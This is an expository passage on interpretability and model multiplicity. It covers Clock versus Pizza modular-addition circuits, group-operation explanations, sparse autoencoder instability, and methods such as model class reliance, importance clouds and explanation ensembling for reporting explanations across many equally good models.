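The whole number k is the frequency, which sets how far apart neighbouring numbers lie on the circle. The Clock algorithm, which Nanda and others had described earlier, adds the two angles by multiplying coordinates:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb).

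It then gives each candidate answer c the score

Clock score = cos(w(a + b − c)),

which is highest when c is the correct sum. For 10 + 3 on a 12-hour clock with k = 1, the angles are 300° and 90°. They add up to 390°, which is the same as 30°, the position of 1.

The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two points instead:

½·(E(a) + E(b)) = cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

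All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre. For 10 + 3 the midpoint is 0.26 from the centre at an angle of 15°. For 6 + 7, which also equals 1, it is 0.97 from the centre at 195°, on the other half of that line. The network therefore has to find which line the midpoint is on, and the regions closest to each line look like slices of pizza. It can do this with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t, which doubles the angle and so turns both 15° and 195° into 30°. The result is

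Pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

The extra factor shrinks the score when a and b are nearly opposite on the circle. In the 12-hour example, 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 both have their midpoint at the centre, so the algorithm can't distinguish their sums. Networks reduce this problem by using several circles with different frequencies, since a pair that is opposite on one circle is usually closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in a Pizza network, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, compared with 91.4% with three circles.

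### What moves a network from one to the other

Clock needs to multiply its two inputs, while Pizza needs only sums and absolute values. A transformer can multiply through attention, which sets how much information passes from one position in the input to another. Its other layers use ReLU units, which can easily compute an absolute value, since |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z).

Zhong and colleagues therefore varied the strength of attention. They replaced the matrix of attention weights M with

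M′ = αM + (1 − α)J,

where every entry of J is 1. With α = 0 the network gives every position the same weight whatever the input, and with α = 1 it has ordinary attention. At low values of α the networks mostly learned Pizza, at high values they mostly learned Clock, and the change between them was sharp. Wider networks needed a higher α to switch to Clock. Some networks seemed to combine the two, with some circles working one way and some the other.

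Two measurements distinguish the algorithms. Gradient symmetricity compares the slope of a score with respect to the first number's vector and its slope with respect to the second number's vector. Pizza depends only on the sum of the two vectors, so the slopes are identical and the measure is 1, but in Clock they generally differ. Distance irrelevance measures whether the difference a − b affects the score of the correct answer:

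distance irrelevance = (average standard deviation among pairs with the same a − b) / (standard deviation among all pairs).

The measure is near 0 if the difference largely determines the score, as in Pizza networks. A perfect Clock network would always give the correct answer a score of 1, so both standard deviations would be 0. The measure for actual Clock networks therefore depends on their imperfections.

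| Network | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
|---|---|---|
| Constant attention (Pizza) | 0.99 | 0.17 |
| Ordinary attention (Clock) | 0.33 | 0.85 |

Feature attributions would not reveal this difference. If we compute Shapley values for the score of the correct answer from the two formulas, a and b each get exactly half of the credit under both algorithms. These attributions faithfully describe how much each input matters and are consistent across the two networks, but they don't show how the networks add.

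A formula can also fit a network's output well when the network uses a different algorithm. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that the Clock formula explains 81% of the variation in artificial Pizza scores, and the Pizza formula 81% of the variation in artificial Clock scores. This overlap follows from the formulas, whose squared correlation is 8/π² ≈ 0.81. An analyst who tested only the Clock formula on a Pizza network could therefore find a good fit and wrongly conclude that the network uses the same algorithm as a Clock network. Comparing how well both formulas fit is more informative. On one circle of Zhong and colleagues' Pizza network, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation and the Clock formula 75%.

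Networks also learn solutions other than Clock and Pizza. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained had clearly circular arrangements of numbers, compared with about 6–12% of networks with two to four layers. In others, the numbers lay along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left those algorithms for later study. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026), by contrast, lists seven studies of modular addition and calls the circle a robust regularity across them. Zhong and colleagues' strict threshold for circularity may explain part of this difference.

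### One algorithm or two?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that Clock and Pizza are two versions of one algorithm. They start from the Chinese remainder theorem, which breaks a problem about a large number into problems about its factors. For example, 91 = 7 × 13. Several numbers from 0 to 90 leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and several leave a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, but only the number 10 does both.

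In their account, networks do something similar even when p is prime and has no factors to use. Each frequency gives high scores to a group of numbers that lie close together on its circle. No single group reliably identifies the answer, but when the network adds the scores from several frequencies, the correct sum gets the highest total. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of frequencies needed for a reasonable lead grows only with the logarithm of p. By their formula, when p = 59, five randomly chosen frequencies are enough, with 90% probability, to put the correct answer ahead of every other by at least a tenth of its score. This is consistent with the three to seven frequencies that earlier studies had found.

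They compare the result to breadth-first search, a standard way of exploring a network of connections. Programmers can implement it with different data structures, but the same description of the search strategy applies to every implementation.

This account is more general because it leaves out details. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that any neuron with a wave-shaped response satisfies their central theorem, so the evidence for a common algorithm comes mainly from their experiments, in which such waves closely fitted the first-layer neurons of many networks. The number of frequencies also varies between networks. Those with one hidden layer and no trainable placement of the numbers learn about p/2 frequencies, which would be 29 for p = 59. An even more abstract description, "computes a + b and takes the remainder", is true of every accurate network by definition but doesn't explain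 how any of them works.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim in *On the geometry and topology of representations* that the Clock as Zhong and colleagues described it does not arise naturally. They downloaded the published Clock and Pizza networks and examined all first-layer neurons that shared a frequency. In both networks, the activity of these neurons formed a flat disc, the shape produced by averaging pairs of points on a circle. They then compared hundreds of newly trained networks, some with constant attention and others with ordinary attention, and found that their neurons responded to the inputs in very similar patterns.

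This is good evidence that the first layers are more alike than the names suggest, but some difference remains. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recomputed both of the earlier measurements and conclude that the two kinds of transformer are very close on all metrics, though their own figures are less clear. On a measure where 0 means that two distributions are identical, the distance between constant and ordinary attention was 0.21 for distance irrelevance but 0.78 for gradient symmetricity, which they label a very strong difference. They also found that a few neurons in the networks with ordinary attention respond to the sum of the angles, as the Clock requires. The earlier account also allows for some overlap between the architectures, since Zhong and colleagues had already described networks that mix both algorithms.

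Whether the networks share a mechanism therefore depends on the level of description.

| What is compared | Do a Clock and a Pizza network agree? |
|---|---|
| Answers | Yes, on all 3,481 inputs |
| Overall strategy | Yes, both combine evidence from several frequencies |
| Placement of numbers | Yes, on circles |
| How the two numbers are combined | Disputed: multiplication against averaging, or mostly averaging in both |
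| Confidence in the answer | No, only Pizza's depends strongly on a − b |
| Frequencies | Often not, even for two networks of the same kind |

The last row follows from counting. For p = 59 there are 29 distinct frequencies, so two networks that each picked three at random would have none in common 71% of the time. In those cases, explanations that listed the frequencies of two Clock networks would not overlap, while explanations that named the algorithm would be identical, and neither kind would be wrong. An analyst who reports that two networks agree should therefore say at which level. A developer who wants to change particular weights needs a more detailed level than a scientist who wants to know what kind of solution networks find.

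### Group operations and a disputed explanation

Modular addition is a group operation, and so is combining permutations. In the permutation task, the network receives two of the 120 possible rearrangements of five objects and must output the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing both in succession. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) used such tasks to test the universality hypothesis.

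Their proposed algorithm uses representations, which assign a matrix ρ(a) to each element a so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining elements. It has three steps:

1. Turn the inputs a and b into the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply them to get ρ(ab).
3. Score each candidate c by the trace of ρ(ab)·ρ(c⁻¹), the sum of the entries on the matrix's diagonal. The trace is largest when c = ab, because the product is then the identity matrix.

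For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2·cos(w(a + b − c)), so the Clock is a special case. For permutations, the simplest useful representation is a single number, +1 or −1, depending on whether a rearrangement takes an even or odd number of swaps. This number can rule out half of the answers but cannot identify the correct one, so networks also need a larger representation.

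Chughtai and colleagues trained networks with two architectures on seven groups and concluded that all of them used this algorithm. But when they trained networks on the permutations of five objects 50 times, changing only the random seed, the networks learned different representations and different numbers of them. These results count against what the paper calls strong universality, in which all similarly trained models contain the same features and circuits, and support weak universality, in which models follow common principles but implement them somewhat arbitrarily.

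Later that year, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the same set-up for permutations but found no need for the matrix multiplication in step 2. They noticed that a neuron's input from each permutation took only a few distinct values. In one of their examples, each of the two permutations contributes 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, and the contributions cancel exactly when the combined permutation puts a certain object in a certain position. If the neuron fires, the object is not in that position. By combining many of these neurons, the network can rule out every answer but one. A set of permutations that all put one object in the same position is an example of a coset, so Stander and colleagues call these coset circuits.

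Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* that both explanations were incomplete. They found that the matrices act on a small set of vectors inside the network by rearranging them. With a set of five vectors, a neuron's input from either permutation can take at most five values, which fits the pattern in Stander and colleagues' example. The representations and the cosets are therefore parts of the same structure.

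Wu and colleagues also tested the explanations in a way that depends less on the analyst's judgement. They wrote a program that uses an explanation to prove a minimum accuracy for a network without trying every input. If the explanation misses something important, the program can prove only a low minimum or needs nearly as much work as an exhaustive check. For permutations of five objects, their explanation gave a guarantee three times faster than checking every input, and the guaranteed accuracy was at least 95% for 45% of the networks. They could not get a useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone. The weaker guarantees for the other 55% could mean that the explanation fits those networks badly or that the proof method is too cautious.

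The dispute is a reason to be cautious about treating consistency as evidence. Chughtai and colleagues' explanation held up across seven groups, two architectures and several seeds, and it passed tests in which they removed parts of the network, but it left out structure that other researchers found in the same kind of network.

### Evidence from larger models

Small networks trained on one mathematical task may be poor guides to large ones. McCracken and colleagues cite *The platonic representation hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024), which found that the internal representations of vision and language models become more similar as the models get larger. If this continues, large models may be more alike than the small networks that researchers can fully analyse.

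Networks with similar representations can still use different mechanisms. Clock and Pizza both place numbers on circles, so comparing only that first step would show close agreement even if the networks then combined the numbers differently. Conversely, Chughtai and colleagues argue that standard similarity measures may miss that two networks learned the same features in different forms.

*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes work by Feucht and others that also found circles in Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta with eight billion parameters. Llama uses one mechanism for ordinary sums, months, weekdays and times of day, instead of a separate one for each cycle. The mechanism consists of circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which suit numbers written in base ten. The small networks had circles too, but their frequencies varied from run to run. The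 general idea therefore recurs in a very different model while the details change, which resembles weak universality. However, results from one model can't establish whether other language models add in the same way, or whether Llama would learn the same circles if Meta trained it again.

### Several explanations of one network

Disagreement between explanations does not always mean that the models differ, because a single model can have several explanations. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the usual standards of mechanistic interpretability lead to a unique explanation. They trained small networks on simple logical functions so that they could list every candidate explanation. In every case, more than one explanation met the standards. Several circuits could reproduce a network's behaviour, a single circuit could have several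 interpretations, and several algorithms could match the network's internal states under causal tests.

A network with redundant parts can have more than one valid circuit for the same behavior. Suppose a network computes "A and B" twice, in separate sets of neurons, and gives a positive answer if either copy does. Each copy reproduces the network's output on its own, so both qualify as circuits. If two analysts study identical networks of this kind and report different circuits, they might wrongly conclude that the networks work differently. An analyst who hopes to find a common mechanism could make the opposite mistake by going through the valid explanations of two networks and reporting the pair that match best.

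Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to rebuild a language model's internal activity from a small number of active features chosen from a long list, which researchers use to label what the model represents. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. For one layer of Llama 3 8B and a list of about 131,000 features, only 30% of the features were shared across training runs. They also found differences between runs in three language models and with several kinds of autoencoder. Features overlapped less for the TopK type, which allows a fixed number of active features at a time, than for an older type that penalizes the total activity.

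The language model was the same each time, so these differences are not evidence of how language models differ from each other. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a useful way of dividing up a model's activity, not a complete list of what the model truly uses. Some of the features that failed to match may still describe the model correctly.

Comparisons between language models need the same kind of control as comparisons based on SHAP or LIME. An analyst has to train several autoencoders on each model and check whether features match less well between models than between autoencoders trained on the same model.

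## Ways to report explanations from many good models

An analyst who has ruled out noise from the explainer and found that good models really differ still has to decide what to tell people. They can report the disagreement, report only what the models agree on, average the explanations, train models that agree more, or use the differences to choose a model. Some of these reports describe a model that someone uses, while others describe the data and the range of models the data allow. Readers can easily mistake one kind for the other.

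### Reporting the range

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, report how much and how little any good model relies on a feature. They start from permutation importance but use a ratio. The model reliance of f on a feature is

MR(f) = (loss of f with that feature scrambled across rows) / (loss of f on the original rows).

A value of 1 means that scrambling makes no difference, and a value of 2 means that it doubles the loss. Model class reliance is the range of these values over the whole Rashomon set:

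[min MR(f), max MR(f)], for all f in the Rashomon set.

For a linear model with two features and squared error, the reliance on x1 is

MR(f) = 1 + 2·w1·(Cov(y, x1) − w2·Cov(x1, x2)) / L(f).

In the earlier linear example, where x1 and x2 have a correlation of 0.95, Cov(y, x1) is 0.975. The model with weights (1, 0) has a loss of 1.025, so its reliance on x1 is 1 + 1.95/1.025 = 2.90. The model with weights (0, 1) has a reliance of exactly 1. Adding the uncorrelated third feature x3 and searching the whole set for ε = 0.05 gives these ranges:

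| Scrambled | Best model | Lowest in the set | Highest in the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1.50 | 0.98 | 3.69 |
| x2 | 1.50 | 0.98 | 3.69 |
| x3 | 1.50 | 1.26 | 1.69 |
| x1 and x2 together | 2.95 | 2.44 | 3.28 |

An analyst who explained only the best model would report that all three features are equally important. The ranges show that every good model needs x3, that a good model can do without either x1 or x2, and that no good model can do without both. (Fisher and colleagues treat values below 1 as no reliance.)

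They also define a conditional version, which scrambles x1 only among rows with the same x2 and so measures what x1 adds beyond x2. In the example, the best model's conditional reliance on x1 is 1.05, and no good model's exceeds 1.11. A scientist deciding whether to pay for a measurement of x1 would want the conditional reliance, while someone auditing a model for its use of x1 would want the ordinary reliance.

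A range of importance values across good models describes the prediction problem and the chosen class of models. It also covers the deployed model if that model is in the set of good models, but it doesn't show where in the range the model lies. Fisher and colleagues relied on this coverage to study COMPAS, whose formula is a trade secret. They trained models to predict the COMPAS scores of 3,373 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and counted a model as good if its loss was at most about 10% above that of a reference model. Scrambling race and sex together raised the reference model's loss by 9%, and no good model's loss by more than 56%. Scrambling age, number of prior offences and whether the charge was a felony raised good models' loss by 77% to 261%.

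They conclude that race and sex play at most a modest role in the score and matter less than the other variables. This conclusion assumes that some good model in their class relies on race and sex, or on unmeasured stand-ins for them, as much as COMPAS does, and nobody outside the company can check that. The comparison is also closer than the ranges suggest, because the two intervals overlap slightly once sampling error is included. The upper limit for race and sex is then 1.73, and the lower limit for the other variables is 1.62.

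Ranges can be too wide to be useful. In simulations, the intervals from model class reliance were typically two to four times as wide as those from an ordinary method that retrains one model on resampled data. But when the linear models were moderately wrong about the shape of the relationship, the wider intervals still covered the true reliance, while the ordinary method began to fail. Both failed when the models were badly wrong. Fisher and colleagues can compute the range for linear models and some kernel methods, but leave neural networks as an open problem.

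### Importance clouds

Separate ranges also don't show how the features trade off. No good model has a reliance of 3.69 on both x1 and x2, or of 1 on both, though a reader might think so from the table.

| Weights (w1, w2) | Reliance on x1 | Reliance on x2 |
|---|---|---|
| (1.21, −0.21) | 3.69 | 1.07 |
| (1, 0) | 2.90 | 1.00 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| (0, 1) | 1.00 | 2.90 |

Dong and Rudin (2019), in *Variable Importance Clouds*, therefore represent each good model as a point whose coordinates are its reliance on each feature. The cloud is the set of these points for all good models, and they plot it two features at a time. A downward slope, which this example would show, means that the features can replace each other, while an upward slope means that models rely on both or on neither.

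Their main example is COMPAS, a recidivism risk score. The news organization ProPublica had fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in it, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race or something closely related to it. Dong and Rudin reject this inference because another model without race might have fitted the scores equally well. In a thought experiment, they suppose that people who have committed a crime are more likely to commit another, whatever their race or age, but that courts are more likely to convict people who are young or black. Race, age and criminal record would then all carry information about past crimes. Some good models would rely mainly on race, others on age and others on criminal record, and the cloud would slope downward between race and criminal record. Hancox-Li reported that Dong and Rudin's analysis of real data found the same trade-off.

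This is more informative than "race is important" or "race is unimportant", but it doesn't explain why race predicts the outcome. In the thought experiment, the real cause is whether someone has committed a crime, which the data doesn't record. All three features stand in for it, and the cloud would look much the same if one of them were the real cause.

*Shapley variable importance clouds for interpretable machine learning* (Ning, Ong and colleagues, 2021) extends the method to Shapley values, which more analysts use, and pools the results across good models. The paper tests this version on criminal justice data and electronic medical records. A practical difficulty with both versions is that the number of plots grows quickly with the number of features. Ten features have 45 pairs, and 50 have 1,225.

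### Reporting only what all good models share

Someone who needs a short answer can instead report only the statements that hold for every good model. In an interview with Scallan (2026), *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*, Cynthia Rudin sorts variables this way, into those important to all good models, to none, or to only some.

Laberge and others (2023) apply the same principle to rankings. They place one feature above another only if every good model does. The result is a partial order, a ranking that may leave some pairs undecided. Leaving a pair undecided is different from calling it a tie, which would mean that the two features are equally important.

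The three-feature linear example shows how this works for one input, with x1 = 0.5, x2 = 0.5 and x3 = 1.5. Each feature's attribution is its weight times its value. The difference between two attributions is therefore linear in the weights, so its minimum and maximum over the Rashomon set have exact formulas.

| Difference in attribution | Best model | Range over all good models | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
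| x3 minus x1 | 0.50 | 0.01 to 0.99 | x3 above x1 |
| x3 minus x2 | 0.50 | 0.01 to 0.99 | x3 above x2 |
| x1 minus x2 | 0.00 | −0.71 to 0.71 | Undecided |

The partial order puts x3 on top and leaves x1 and x2 unranked below it. It never contradicts a good model, and the impossibility theorem doesn't apply to it because it doesn't have to rank every pair. It is also the only kind of report here that is true of both the data's good models and the deployed model, as long as the deployed model is one of them.

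The partial order omits facts about a single model that don't hold for all the good models. For example, a lender's model with weights (1, 0) ignores x2 entirely, and a customer with a mistake in x1 would need to know that. The partial order doesn't show it because other good models use x2.

Requiring unanimity also makes the partial order sensitive to which models are included. In the example, raising ε from 0.05 to 0.052 would admit a model that ranks x1 above x3 and leave the order empty. If analysts can only sample the set, as with neural networks, each new model can only remove statements from the order. A partial order from 20 networks may therefore contain statements that a 21st would remove.

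### Reporting a distribution

A single unusual model can widen a range or break a partial order. Reporting how common each explanation is among good models reduces this problem. Donnelly and others (2023) do this with the Rashomon importance distribution. They repeatedly resample the dataset, find the good models for each resample, and combine the importance values into one distribution for each feature. Resampling matters because a slightly different dataset would have a somewhat different Rashomon set.

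In the two-feature example, the weight of x1 ranges from −0.22 to 1.22, so some good models give it the wrong sign. If every point in the ellipse counts equally, only 9.5% of the set has a negative weight for x1. An analyst can then report that x1 raises the prediction in the large majority of good models, which the range alone would not support.

But that percentage depends on how the analyst weights the models. If they weight models by how often training produces them, a linear regression fitted to 20 observations would have a negative weight for x1 about 24% of the time, and one fitted to 2,000 observations practically never would. All three figures are correct, each for a different way of weighting the models. A range doesn't require this choice because it depends only on which models are in the set, but anyone who reports a distribution should say what they mean by a "share of good models".

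Cavus and others (2026) apply the idea to partial dependence profiles, which are curves showing how a model's average prediction changes with one feature. The four models in the Rashomon quartet have very different curves for x3, so showing the spread around the average curve would warn readers not to trust it for that feature.

A distribution, like the cloud, describes the data and a class of models. The deployed model is one draw from that distribution and may be unusual.

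### Averaging many models

Averaging removes the disagreement from the report. In *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling*, Ley, Tang and colleagues (2023) average the models themselves, combining the outputs of several neural networks into an ensemble and then explaining the ensemble.

The researchers trained 1,000 networks on each of five financial datasets, varying only the starting weights. They built ensembles from separate groups of these networks and measured how often two ensembles had the same top five features with the same signs. They also tried two ways to get more from each trained network. One adds small random changes to a network's weights and averages the results. The other finds a path between two trained networks along which the loss stays nearly constant, and adds networks from that path to the ensemble. The results below use SmoothGrad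 as the explainer and four trained networks per ensemble.

| Dataset | Features | Single networks | Plain ensembles | Ensembles with both additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give Me Some Credit | 10 | 57% | 75% | 83% |
| Adult Income | 6 | 29% | 48% | 61% |
| HELOC (home equity loans) | 23 | 6% | 25% | 55% |
| German Credit | 70 | 1% | 9% | 17% |
| Default Credit | 90 | 0% | 4% | 11% |

The additions reduce the number of networks that have to be trained. When Ley and colleagues explained the models with plain gradients, reaching about 40% agreement on HELOC took 12 trained networks in a plain ensemble and 2 with both additions. Passing 60% on Adult Income took 20 in a plain ensemble and 4 with both additions. The additions don't reduce the work of prediction, because the ensemble still has to run all the extra networks each time. With 70 or 90 features, two ensembles of four still rarely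 agreed.

DASH, the method that Caraker and colleagues recommend, averages importances instead. The analyst trains 25 or more models with different seeds, computes each feature's average SHAP size in each model, and takes the mean over the models. The number of models needed depends on the features being compared. Let Δ be the true gap between two features' average importances, and σ the standard deviation of that gap from model to model. Caraker and colleagues give a minimum of

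M = 2.71·σ²/Δ², rounded up.

The constant is the square of 1.645. If the average gap is roughly normally distributed, an ensemble of this size puts the two features in the wrong order 5% of the time. For an error rate of 1%, the constant would be 5.41.

| Gap as a share of its standard deviation (Δ/σ) | Models for a 5% error | Models for a 1% error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 22 |
| 0.2 | 68 | 136 |
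| 0.1 | 271 | 542 |

Caraker and colleagues state that 25 models reduce the flip rate below 1%. By this calculation, that holds only if the gap is at least 0.47 standard deviations. Interchangeable features have a gap of zero, so no number of models is enough and the method should report a tie. Because two averages are almost never exactly equal, Caraker and colleagues add a test in which the analyst treats the order as unstable if the average gap is less than 1.96 standard errors.

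### Does an average describe any model?

An average of explanations may not describe any trained model, as with Bensmail's gene lists. Whether this matters depends on what the analyst averaged and which model makes the decisions.

SHAP values are linear in the model, so averaging several models' SHAP values for an input gives the SHAP values of an ensemble that averages their outputs, provided the explainer's settings are the same. The averaged explanation is therefore faithful if a lender deploys the ensemble, but if it deploys only one member, the average explains a different model. Under squared error, the ensemble is also at least as accurate as its members are on average. For example, the linear models at the two tips of the ellipse each have a loss of 1.05, while their average has weights (0.5, 0.5) and a loss of 1.

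DASH loses this property because it removes the signs before averaging. In the two tip models, x1 has weights of 1.21 and −0.21, which average 0.5. Their sizes, 1.21 and 0.21, average 0.71. If both models also gave x3 a weight of 0.5, DASH would rank x1 and x2 above x3, although the ensemble gives all three the same weight. The DASH ranking correctly summarizes how much the separate models use each feature, but it doesn't explain the ensemble.

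D'Amour's doubt about averaging contradictory causal models applies even when the ensemble itself is deployed. An explanation may describe the ensemble faithfully even though the ensemble is wrong about the world. In experiments by D'Amour and colleagues, averaging could improve results on stress tests, such as pixelated photographs, but when the members' results varied a lot, the average sometimes did worse than the best member.

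An analyst who has a relevant stress test can use it to choose a model, and then has less need to average. One argument for averaging is that nobody knows which member is best before running the test, and an average at least avoids the worst ones. D'Amour recommends adding information to training through precise requirements, subject knowledge and better data. Averaging a model that recognizes wolves with one that recognizes snow would produce a model that partly detects snow, whereas an average of Clock and Pizza networks would still add correctly.

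Averaging explanations across models is of more limited use to a scientist. It makes a finding less likely to depend on one random seed, but as more models are added, the average approaches the mean for that training procedure, and a different procedure can have a different mean. Ley and colleagues acknowledge that they used only one group of training settings per dataset.

### Making models agree

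Developers can also try to reduce disagreement during training. They then have to check whether the models changed or only their explanations did.

Schwarzschild and others (2023) add a penalty to the loss when two explainers disagree about the network being trained. The penalty applies to disagreement between explainers, so it doesn't make separately trained networks use the same features. It can work by changing the network. For example, many explainers agree on a linear model, so training can lower the penalty by making the network more nearly linear. A developer who wants the explainers to agree should therefore also check how much accuracy the network loses by becoming simpler.

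Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2022), in *Using model explanations to guide deep learning models towards consistent explanations*, address differences between models directly. They train ten sub-models together, each with its own random seed or order of training examples. A small additional network, the discriminator, receives the SHAP explanations and tries to guess which sub-model each came from. The sub-models learn both to predict correctly and to make the discriminator guess wrong:

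loss = Σᵢ (prediction error of sub-model i) − β·(discriminator's error on the explanations of sub-model i).

The final prediction is the average of the sub-models' predictions. Watson and colleagues tested this on health records and genetic data. Their consistency score is higher when a classifier has more trouble telling which of two models an explanation came from. The last two columns show accuracy, except in the second row, which gives R², and the last row, which gives a score for how well the model separates patients who die from those who survive.

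| Task | Consistency, ordinary models | Consistency, new ensembles | Consistency, one sub-model alone | Performance, ordinary models | Performance, new ensembles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High blood sugar, yes or no | 0.59 | 0.94 | 0.26 | 83.1 | 72.3 |
| Blood sugar level | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Malignant tumour | 0.12 | 0.45 | 0.14 | 91.8 | 87.4 |
| DNA type | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.29 | 99.2 | 97.9 |
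| Kingdom of organism | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.02 | 85.3 | 89.1 |
| Death in intensive care | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 78.0 | 77.3 |

Consistency rose on all six tasks, but performance fell on five. Watson and colleagues call the losses slight and say that performance stayed within 10% of the ordinary models. On the first task, which had the most consistent explanations, accuracy fell by 10.8 percentage points. This is worrying because the method has a degenerate solution. Watson and colleagues point out that the discriminator relies on differences in importance, which sub-models could remove by giving the same output for every patient. Comparing the ensembles' 72.3% accuracy on the first task with the share of patients in the larger class would show how close they came to doing this.

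To find out whether the models changed, Watson and colleagues measured how well the SHAP values matched changes in the models' outputs. The new ensembles scored about as well as the ordinary models, so they conclude that the gain in consistency came from the models and not from SHAP. The lower accuracy partly supports this conclusion, since a change in the explanations alone could not have affected accuracy.

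It is less clear that training made the sub-models use the same features. When Watson and colleagues replaced the ensemble with one randomly chosen sub-model, consistency was lower than for ordinary models on five of the six tasks. They attribute much of the ensemble's consistency to averaging. A more direct test, which wouldn't depend on SHAP, would be to corrupt one feature at a time and compare how much the predictions of separately trained ensembles change. The same corruptions should affect the ensembles similarly if they learned to use the same features.

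Developers can build the terms of the explanation into a language model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* labels more than a trillion tokens of text with over 33,000 concepts and introduces Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model. In a step near the model's output, the contributions of the concepts, plus a remainder, add up exactly to the score of each possible next token. This step accounts for 4% of the parameters. The model scores within about 10% of the average of similarly sized open models, which used roughly 2 to 16 times as much computation in training.

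Here the explanation describes a step the model performs, so there is no doubt that the model changed. But the exact sum covers only that step. It shows how much the concept "medicine" contributed to a word, but not how the earlier layers detected that the text was about medicine. The remainder also has no human-readable label. Two training runs with the same library could produce models that agree on every concept but detect those concepts from different evidence.

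### Using the differences to choose a model

An organization can treat the Rashomon set as a list of candidate models to choose from, instead of reporting or reducing the disagreement. Rudin and colleagues argued for this in 2024, and Rudin repeated the argument to Scallan with an example from Con Edison, the New York power company. Its engineers wanted to predict which parts of the grid needed repair, but a complex model recommended repairs that made no sense. When Rudin switched to simple models, the engineers could read them and point out mistakes in the data. The corrected models became more accurate than the complex ones.

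A developer can also choose among good models to enforce a rule. If some good models don't use race or gender, Dong and Rudin recommend choosing one of them, since the loss of accuracy is small by definition. In the two-feature example, a developer who may not use x2 can choose weights of (0.975, 0), which raises the loss by 0.024. But the remaining feature is strongly correlated with x2, so most of the information in x2 still affects the prediction. Fisher and colleagues make the same point about prior convictions for minor offences, which can carry information about race because police arrest some groups disproportionately. A model that doesn't rely on race can therefore still treat racial groups differently, so the developer has to check its decisions as well as its features.

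Candidates are harder to find for image classifiers. In *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) look for a "Rashomon slice", a small group of accurate models that differ clearly in how they make predictions. Each model first detects named concepts in an image, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then predicts the class from those concepts. The models are trained together and share most of their parameters, but each has a small module of its own, and the training objective rewards differences in how they use the concepts. Feng and colleagues report that this produced more varied models than earlier methods and used much less memory.

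Because the search looks for differences, a slice shows which kinds of good model exist but not how common they are. This suits someone choosing a model. For example, a biologist could reject a model that identifies a bird mainly by its background and keep an equally accurate one that uses the beak. Each explanation describes one model that the biologist can deploy, not an average or a bound across models.

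Feng and colleagues also use the slice to decide when a system should decline to answer. A rule that abstains when the models predict different classes would catch some doubtful images but miss those where they predict the same class from different concepts. To catch those, the system would also have to compare the concepts.
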